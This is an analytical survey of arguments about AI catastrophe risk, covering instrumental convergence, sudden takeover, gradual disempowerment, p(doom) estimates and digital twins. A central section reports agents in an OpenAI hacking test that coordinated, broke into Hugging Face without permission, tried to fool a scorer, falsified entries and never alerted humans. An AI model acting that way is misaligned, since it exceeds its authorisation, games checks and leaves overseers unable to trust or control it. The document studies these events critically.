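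This explanation assumes that a machine has something like human feelings or ambitions, and that they last from one task to the next. The standard reply, given by the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is that intelligence is the ability to find ways to achieve a goal and does not supply the goal. Humans care about rank and territory because ancestors who competed for them left more descendants, but computers did not develop through that kind of competition. LeCun often adds that the people most eager to dominate others are seldom the most intelligent.

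The dominance objection answers the Terminator scenario fairly well. But a machine doesn't need a drive of its own to come into conflict with people, because the goal somebody gives it may be enough. LeCun has also put the chance of an AI catastrophe below that of an asteroid strike, according to New Humanist. The dominance objection can't justify an estimate that low, because it removes only one of the reasons to expect trouble.

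Critics also accuse the pessimists of anthropomorphism, or ascribing human traits to something that is not human. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, responded to this charge in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. She accepts that the drives of AI systems are in many ways alien. But developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which gives it human concepts such as sacrifice, and then reward it for succeeding at difficult tasks, which makes it pursue goals inventively. One should therefore expect some human-like behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. A model trained on thousands of stories about rebellious robots might even act one out, and if it had access to a real bank account, it could do harm without feeling any resentment.

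### Gorillas, ants and a new species

Arguments that compare people to animals do not assume that the machine would be malicious. Stuart Russell points out that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line, and that gorillas now survive only if humans let them. Stephen Hawking imagined someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, spoke of an artificial species.

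People harmed gorillas because they wanted the forests where gorillas lived. Humans are just as superior to the worms around deep-sea vents, but have mostly left them alone because they wanted nothing from that part of the sea. The comparison with gorillas therefore assumes that machines and people will compete for the same resources. They might, since data centres use land, water and electricity, but this doesn't follow from superiority alone. People can also train machines to be helpful and discard those that aren't, which gorillas could not do with early humans.

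*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) offers a reason why that advantage might not save us. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as there is variation, traits carry over to the next generation, and some variants spread better than others. AI systems arguably meet all three conditions, because companies build many kinds, develop new ones from old ones and copy whatever does well.

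Hendrycks then gives an example in which one company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal, so it tends to win, and the honest company has to do the same or lose business. Generations of software can also succeed each other far faster than human ones. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, by which he means that they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. He argues that even if some developers build altruistic systems, other developers' systems will outcompete them.

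*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" in a sense that covers some quite innocent behaviour. It counts an AI system as selfish if the system helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control, even though the system might only be trying to be useful.

The obvious reply is that AI systems are products. According to a popular article in Fair Observer on why AI would want to kill us, present systems do not reproduce freely or compete for resources on their own account, and probably never will. Hendrycks's argument doesn't require them to, because companies do the copying. But that makes the process more like breeding than evolution in the wild, and breeders turned wolves into sheepdogs. On this view, selection should favour agents that treat people well, because a company whose agent robs its customers will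 soon lose them.

Selection should at least favour agents that appear to treat their buyers well. But buyers can reward only what they notice, and they may not mind harm that falls on somebody else, as in the example of the law-breaking agent. Human companies face the same temptation, and courts, fines and inspectors partly restrain them. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on selection being stronger than both those institutions and what developers do in training. He claims only that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development", which is too weak to make selfish agents likely.

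The word "species" also suggests that AI systems have interests in common. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". AI systems don't share genes as biological relatives do, and two competing companies' products may have little else in common, so it is not obvious why they would side with each other against their owners.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The third explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals favour the same means. Steve Omohundro proposed it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates: staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring resources, information and better cognitive abilities. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched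 off, so it has a reason to stay in operation even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

Suppose a robot values a delivered coffee at 1 and everything else at 0, and estimates a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it can disable the switch without hindering the delivery, its expected score rises to 1. It therefore disables the switch, though it neither fears death nor dislikes the person who might switch it off.

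In a public argument with Russell in 2019, LeCun replied that designers would simply add safeguards to the objective. In the example, any penalty above 0.05 for touching the switch is enough. But if someone is already reaching for the switch and the robot estimates a 90 per cent chance of shutdown, the penalty has to be above 0.9. The penalty also covers only the switch, and the robot could get the same benefit by locking the door or telling a plausible lie, so the designer has to anticipate those too. Russell prefers to make the robot unsure what people want, so that it treats a hand on the switch as evidence that it is making a mistake. This would remove the incentive itself, if developers knew how to train a capable system to reason that way reliably.

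Both remedies concern design and leave open how general the problem is. Tarsney asks what can be predicted about a rational agent whose goals are completely unknown. Suppose, for example, that a shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If every ranking of the ten outcomes is equally likely, the shutdown outcome ranks first in one case in ten, and the agent prefers to stay on in the other nine. Alexander Turner and colleagues had proved related results in 2021 for agents that maximise a reward over time.

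Tarsney also proves that this kind of reasoning often can't predict what an agent will do. For example, an agent might have to choose between one option that leads to outcomes A or B and another that leads to C or D. Neither option gives it more power in a sense that holds for all goals, so an observer who doesn't know its goal can't predict its choice. The thesis becomes more predictive when an agent can gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because that includes almost everything the other options offer. The thesis is therefore hard to test where it predicts best, because nobody wants to give an agent that opportunity.

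Nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. Tarsney says a case for catastrophe needs two further premises: that developers can't be confident they have trained the tendency to seek power out of a system before they release it, and that a superhuman system which kept the tendency would be catastrophic. He defends neither, and thinks it is unclear whether training the tendency out will be that hard.

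### How much power, and at what cost?

New Humanist puts instrumental convergence to its readers as the idea that a superintelligence, whatever its goal, "will seek more resources and remove obstacles". That is a much stronger claim than Tarsney's. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that such summaries run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
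2. A wide range of agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently and catastrophically.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice all the others to the one that power would help it achieve. Getting from the first claim to the third requires showing that AI systems will care so little about people that they would accept disempowering humanity to achieve their other goals. Some misalignment is not enough to show this, because a system that slightly overvalued situations in which humans drink green tea would be misaligned but give no cause for worry.

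The pessimists' best evidence is that training often gives machines the wrong goal. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run trials.

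Thorstad replies that these real systems were very simple, and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model could tell right from wrong in that case, but much weaker evidence of what an agent will do days into a task that it can't complete honestly. OpenAI's agents provided better evidence in July 2026, the month after the date on Thorstad's paper.

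### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI's agents caused more than one incident in 2026. Willison notes that they attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages, in May. Their attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the most useful for this question because outside investigators could read what the agents wrote as they worked.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, in which each agent had to exploit a given flaw in a given program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered each other, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and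 files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours they had figured out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scoring program would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They then spent days trying to fool this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check in place, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the answers they had.

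METR had an AI model label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
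| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly everything on the list concerns passing a test, and it includes neither resentment of humans nor a wish to rule. But the agents did seek things that are useful for many purposes, such as better internet access, often without a clear idea of how these would help. Cotra told Patel that the agents did much of this for "instrumental convergence-type reasons", which seems a fair description.

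The agents' attitude to their own survival also fits the thesis, though it is not what the films would lead people to expect. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, because the results would help the others. One that believed its own chances were already gone wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If staying in operation is only a means, an agent has little reason to keep running once its own goal is out of reach. These agents had also come to value the group's success. METR did not notice any of them free-riding on the others' work, so they shared more of an interest than the objection to the word "species" would suggest, though they were nearly all copies of the same model.

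Part of this has a less philosophical explanation. Cotra says that, according to OpenAI's own report, some training runs had rewarded attempts to break out of the test environment, and the use of message boards had at least occurred in training. So the agents may have acted partly out of something like habit. Habit can't explain the whole plan, since no training run included days of research followed by an attack on Hugging Face, and Cotra thinks the agents combined trained tendencies with general planning. The rewards are also the best evidence so far for a modest version of Hendrycks's argument, because a selection process that people ran for commercial reasons favoured traits they did not want.

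### Knowing better and doing it anyway

The agents knew that they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would be social engineering. But METR found that such doubts rarely changed what agents did. Over 90 per cent of those already active on the main message board joined the attack. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

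This weakens Thorstad's use of the tumour question. Language models understand a good deal about right and wrong, as these agents did, but that understanding had little effect on the agents' behaviour. In Thorstad's terms, several hundred agents robbed the bank for a test score. Their behaviour still fell far short of the third claim on his list. An agent that will break into a company's servers to pass a test may or may not be willing to harm people on a large scale, and one agent that continued the attack avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk.

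Some critics reject any talk of what the agents wanted. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices. She says the company benefits from attributing autonomy or intent to its models because this shifts the blame. The mathematician Ann Dooms criticised Patel's description of the agents as successive "AI civilisations", according to VUB, her university in Brussels.

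Khlaaf is right that OpenAI is responsible, and "civilisations" is too grand a word for a week of cheating. But a company can be negligent and its product can still pursue a goal. The owner of a guard dog that gets out and bites someone is at fault because dogs have inclinations of their own. Justin Cappos of New York University describes the behaviour more soberly in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, saying that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless somebody has explicitly trained them not to. This is probably too sweeping as a general law, since some agents held back, but it describes most of them well.

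The incident therefore supports the claim that AI systems will exceed their authority in pursuit of a task, in large numbers and for days at a time, but not the idea that they wish to displace humanity. The agents mostly tried to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents also did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers, a step one would expect from a system with long-term plans for its own future.

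The lack of a grand motive is only partly comforting. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, mostly obvious small tests, and the techniques behind them would mislead a human reader as easily as a scoring program. Cotra also thinks these motives are much closer to ones that could lead to a takeover than any known six months earlier. Cheating used to take a single agent minutes or hours, whereas these projects ran for about five days and outlasted some of the agents working on them. Lasting goals make both the species comparison and instrumental convergence more worrying.

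This is one incident, and the evidence has gaps. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the attack to a single unreleased model, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent", so other models may well behave better. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity they were studying. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded investigating whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

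## How could human civilisation be displaced?

Two main accounts describe how AI systems could go from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face to displacing humanity. In a sudden takeover, a misaligned superintelligence gains so much power that nobody can stop it. In gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence without any AI system seizing power, because companies and governments need them less and less.

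### Sudden takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the best-known version of the sudden route. Their thesis is conditional. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes it as covering any group that builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Adler, who reviewed the book, points out that the argument doesn't apply if AI progress tapers out before then. The route has four steps:

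1. Somebody trains a superintelligence with roughly today's methods.
2. Training leaves it with goals that nobody chose, and its makers don't notice or can't correct them.
3. It gains enough power that people acting together could not stop it.
4. It pursues its goals, and everyone dies as a side effect.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds a further premise that the book barely defends, namely that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. If somebody could build one that only answered questions honestly, the second step would fail. Companies will probably build systems with that power, because customers pay for agents that finish long jobs, but nobody has established that a superintelligence can't soon be built without it.

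According to Adler, Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment with enough attempts, but might get only one attempt with a superintelligence. Engineers learned to build safe aircraft partly by studying crashes, but if a superintelligence failed, there might be nobody left to investigate. Weaker systems can fail first, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so a lot depends on whether the lessons apply to stronger ones. The Argument lists as one of the book's explicit premises that all existing plans to prevent our extinction are "clearly doomed", which is a very strong claim to make about every plan.

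For the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the conflict to chess, where modern programs easily beat the best human players. Someone can be confident that the program will win without predicting its moves. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, whereas an AI system would start without an army, land or power stations of its own. A chess program with only its king would lose to any beginner who knows how to checkmate. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, says the book leaves open whether such a takeover would succeed, how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

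### Gradual disempowerment

People earn money because somebody wants their work, and they can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want that money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* on this mutual dependence. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of its output for over a century. People also steer the economy deliberately, for instance through boycotts and strikes, but Kulveit and colleagues think that more of people's influence comes from the economy's need for human labour. This influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

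AI systems that worked better or more cheaply than people would break the circle. A firm that kept people in charge of its purchases and investments would lose business to one that didn't. Workers and employers would stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which would give employers even more reason to automate. Wages might be a poor warning sign, because in the paper's simple model they rise for a while as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete.

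The result might be only relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on dividends or a state income but control a shrinking share of resources. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. Horses are a precedent for displacement without hostility, although unlike people they couldn't vote or own shares. Their number in the United States fell from over 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

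States have needed their citizens too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with AI systems would have less reason to listen to anyone. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and can therefore ignore their citizens more. This isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals and staff its police force.

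The argument about culture is the most original. Ideas used to spread only through people, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can invent ideas and pass them on to each other. The paper's example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in training data. A few lines of prompting could later get other companies' models to behave similarly. This is weak evidence that machines can sustain a culture by themselves, since people did most of the spreading.

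These changes could reinforce each other. If the state made up for lost wages by sharing out the profits of AI, people would depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them for its taxes. This remedy would work only if citizens kept control of the state, but by then they would have lost much of their influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

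Pensioners are probably the best counterexample. They do no paid work, yet governments in many democracies are afraid to offend them because they have votes and savings. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs. That is true, and nobody has observed what happens to voting rights when a state needs no workers, so neither side has a direct test.

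*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. This is a real weakness, because a country with mass unemployment and riots might stop building data centres, or its companies might run out of customers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the route as a flow chart in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to live. Governments would have many opportunities to step in before that point.

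Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and to spend more and more of their work controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that pay for such control to lose ground to competitors. They disagree about whether human supervision is a cost or an advantage to a firm, which depends partly on law. If companies have to pay for the damage their unsupervised agents cause, supervision may well be worth the money.

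The two routes need quite different things to be true:

| Assumption | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| AI far exceeds the best humans | Yes | No, it only has to be a better bargain |
| AI systems have goals that nobody intended | Yes | No, each can do what its owner asks |
| AI systems seek power | Yes | No |
| AI does nearly all paid work | Not beforehand | Yes |
| Why people don't stop it | They notice too late or are too weak | Each company or country would lose by stopping first |

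Solving alignment would therefore block the sudden route but leave the gradual one open.

### From power to extinction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He considers the book by Yudkowsky and Soares the best attempt, but finds its extinction scenarios weak. He also complains that the pessimists are imagining the biggest war ever but know nothing about war.

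Marcus is right that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and even the Black Death left about half of Europe alive. Defenders of the book can reply that a more intelligent opponent would choose a method its victims hadn't thought of. This has some merit, but it can't be checked because it doesn't name a method. A better reply is that extinction doesn't require a war, since people have wiped out many species just by taking their land. But humans can live almost anywhere, and species like that cope best with losing land.

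A more common objection is that software cannot do physical work by itself. One sceptic quoted in the tabloid RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns* (2026) asked, "Who is the physical actuator there?" AI systems also depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a machine that killed everyone would soon stop working. The usual reply is that people would do the physical work at first. Many people follow instructions from strangers if they are paid, and an AI system could pay or deceive people into maintaining it until robots could do the work.

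This reply is effective against the claim that machines could never do without us. It is less convincing as part of a sudden takeover, because a machine that needs human help for ten years has to avoid discovery or defeat for that long. It also has a strong reason to keep people alive during that time. A machine's dependence on people is therefore a better argument against early extinction than against loss of control.

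Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host (and not the Narayanan of *AI as Normal Technology*), makes an economic objection in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with Shapira. He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so the market will keep any single AI system from taking control of the future. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of a single system taking over the world, but not to gradual disempowerment, because in that scenario customers pay for the data centres.

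An off switch works if people notice the problem, agree that it is one and know which machines to turn off. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face in July until Hugging Face told it. A superintelligence would presumably try harder to hide, or copy itself to computers that its makers don't own. But every AI system so far has run on hardware that somebody could unplug, and monitoring can improve. If AI displaced people gradually, the switch would still work, but nobody would want to use it because the same systems would be running the hospitals and paying the pensions. Butler made this point about dependence on steam engines in 1872.

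Even a machine that couldn't be stopped might have better options than extermination. It could trade with people, confine them or ignore them. The standard reply is that it might want the resources people live on, or fear that they would build a rival superintelligence. But it could prevent a rival by controlling the chip factories, and the resources that eight billion people need are small compared with what a machine able to leave the planet could reach. Whether it would leave people those resources may depend on whether it cared about them at all. Predicting extinction therefore requires a further assumption about the machine's goals, though people who survived under its control would still be disempowered.

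### What people mean by p(doom)

People in the field informally give their p(doom), an estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction. The number means little without a stated outcome, deadline and set of assumptions. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) mocks the title phrase, which comes from an Anthropic researcher, by asking which outcomes are similarly bad. Prakash Narayanan puts his p(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero", yet he sees a 5 per cent chance that by then every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one, which many people would call doom.

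The estimate from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, comes from a tabloid report, the Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity*. Alex Turner's figure comes from another, RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). The tournament figures below are from a months-long exercise the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants tried to change each other's minds.

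| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind (2026) | 1 in 3 | AI kills humanity within ten years |
| Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission | 15% | Her p(doom) |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| AI experts in the tournament (2022) | 3% (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament (2022) | 0.38% (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
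| Noah Smith, economist | 0.1% | His p(doom) |
| Prakash Narayanan, podcast host | 0 | Doom by 2050 |

Khan cited her figure of 15 per cent as evidence of optimism. The medians also don't show the disagreement within each group. Among the AI experts in the tournament, a quarter gave 12 per cent or more and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less.

The largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, shows how much a question's wording matters. It had 2,778 respondents, though not all of them got every question. Those asked for the probability of future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ..." gave a median answer of 5 per cent. The median was 10 per cent for a question that counted the same outcome only if it came from a human inability to control advanced AI systems. A disaster from one particular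 cause can't be more probable than the same disaster from any cause, so the respondents were evidently not calculating their answers from a worked-out model. Both questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so neither figure is an estimate of the probability of extinction alone.

### Multiplying the steps

One way to make an estimate less arbitrary is to break the argument into steps and multiply their probabilities. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Here are two people who disagree moderately about each step:

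| Step | Doubter | Worrier |
|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass us | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| If so, they act against us or without regard to us | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| If so, we fail to prevent it | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| If so, they take our place | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All four | About 5% | About 43% |

Their final estimates differ by a factor of almost nine, although both think machines will probably surpass us and neither gave an outlandish answer at any step. Adding steps also tends to lower the final estimate, because each one multiplies it by a number below 1, so someone who wants a low p(doom) can get one by splitting the scenario into enough steps.

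The product gives the probability of only one route. If five independent routes to the same outcome each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Refuting one story about killer robots therefore doesn't settle the overall probability.

Steps can also depend on each other. If someone gives each of four steps a probability of one half and the steps are independent, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent. But suppose the person is unsure whether controlling AI is hard or easy, with even odds, and each step has a 90 per cent chance if it is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Each step alone still has a probability of one half, but the chance of all four is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, which is about 33 per cent. If the first step happens, that is evidence that control is hard, so the probability of the second should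 rise from 50 to 82 per cent. People easily forget to raise it.

The 33 per cent is an average of two possibilities, one in which the risk is about 66 per cent and one in which it is almost nothing, so it describes neither. Bates makes a related point in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* about conditional probabilities that are uncertain by orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6 per cent, but he warns that such averages are misleading and prefers to show the whole range of possible risks. Such a range is useful for deciding what to investigate, but anyone who must make a decision before investigating still needs the average.

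### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor examine how a forecaster might justify a probability of human extinction by AI, and find none of the methods reliable enough for policy. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents, but there are no earlier cases of extinction by AI, and neither animal extinctions nor the industrial revolution are similar enough to help. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because small ones hit the earth often and physics connects the two, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

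A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was the worse forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

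Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the probability estimates is convincing, but it applies equally to low estimates and to their own essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismisses the essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which probabilities express degrees of belief. This is unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that a government owes its citizens a better reason than a guess before it restricts what they do.

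A stronger answer is that governments have to act under uncertainty anyway, and leaving AI alone is also a decision. How much the uncertainty matters depends on what the policy costs. Suppose a government values each life at 1 million dollars, so that eight billion lives are worth 8,000 trillion. A 10 billion dollar inspection programme would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by slightly more than one in a million, and a government could consider it without a precise p(doom). A halt to AI development that cost 10 trillion dollars would have to lower the probability by 0.125 percentage points. That is an eightieth of the risk if p(doom) is 10 per cent, and a third of it if the superforecasters are right. If Smith is right, even a halt that removed the risk entirely would cost more than it was worth.

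So the probability estimates matter most for expensive policies, which they are least able to justify. Counting the value of all future generations doesn't solve this, because almost any policy then seems worthwhile at any probability above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. They prefer policies that help across a wide range of risks, and in their essay on normal technology they recommend making society more resilient. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that subjective estimates may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use methods for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability.

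The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely this was. The attack on Hugging Face five months later was not a loss of control by the report's definition, because OpenAI could still contain its agents once it knew about the attack.

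## How completely can a person be simulated?

The popular claim about digital life is that software could reproduce people so completely that nothing important would be missing. This is much bolder than saying a machine can take over someone's job, which it can do without resembling them at all.

Most people know the claim from fiction. In the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023), a computer scientist loads a digital copy of his dead daughter into increasingly powerful computers so that she can live a full life, much as Descartes, according to legend, rebuilt his daughter in clockwork. Some characters in the film would rather move humanity into computers than move the Earth to another star. In "Be Right Back" (2013), an episode of the British series *Black Mirror*, a company builds a chatbot from a dead man's messages and online posts, and later gives it a body. In another episode,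 "San Junipero" (2016), dying people can move into a simulated seaside town. In the animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023), a laser destroys a man's brain while scanning it layer by layer, and a company runs the scan as software.

The chatbot in "Be Right Back" starts with only what the man wrote and posted, whereas the software in *Pantheon* starts with his whole brain. "Completely" can therefore mean at least three things:

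1. The copy says and does what the person would say and do.
2. The copy also produces this behaviour in the way the person's brain does.
3. The copy reproduces the whole physical system, down to the molecules.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches only the behaviour and "emulation" for one that also reproduces its causes. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory not mentioned in the diary, the model would probably invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

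### Two hours of conversation

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to copy the behaviour of real people. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer talked to each for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. The questions ranged from the person's life story to their views on policing. Each "generative agent" was a language model with the full interview transcript in its prompt and an instruction to imitate the person.

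The agents and the people then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The people answered them again two weeks later to show how consistent their own answers were, since an agent can hardly be expected to match a person's answers better than the person does. Each agent's normalised accuracy is the share of the person's original answers it matched, divided by the share the person repeated. The average was 0.85, with agents matching about 69 per cent of the answers and people repeating about 81 per cent.

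News reports that AI can copy a person with 85 per cent accuracy therefore overstate the raw figure. They also leave out how accurately one could predict the answers without knowing anything about the person. A revised version of the study, which uses the much newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and 150 questions, allows this comparison. The last column divides each figure by the people's own consistency.

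| Source of the answers | Match with the person's answers | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Giving the most common answer to every question would already score 0.75. Using the interview closes half of the gap between that score and the consistency of the person's own answers, and using the interview and surveys together closes two thirds of it. This is a real achievement, but a much smaller one than a score of 0.92 suggests.

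The agents also need surprisingly little material. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview, the match fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. They estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. The model can make sensible guesses like this from a few facts and a lot of general knowledge about people, without anything like a copy of someone's mind.

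The agents were worse at predicting decisions about real money. Participants played five economic games, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents built from interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Hours of self-description therefore gave the agents no advantage over the average. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The agents leaned too far towards the choices that earn the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

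### Digital twins in new situations

A "digital twin" in this research is a language model given detailed information about one person. In the hardest test so far, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing news, and compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes.

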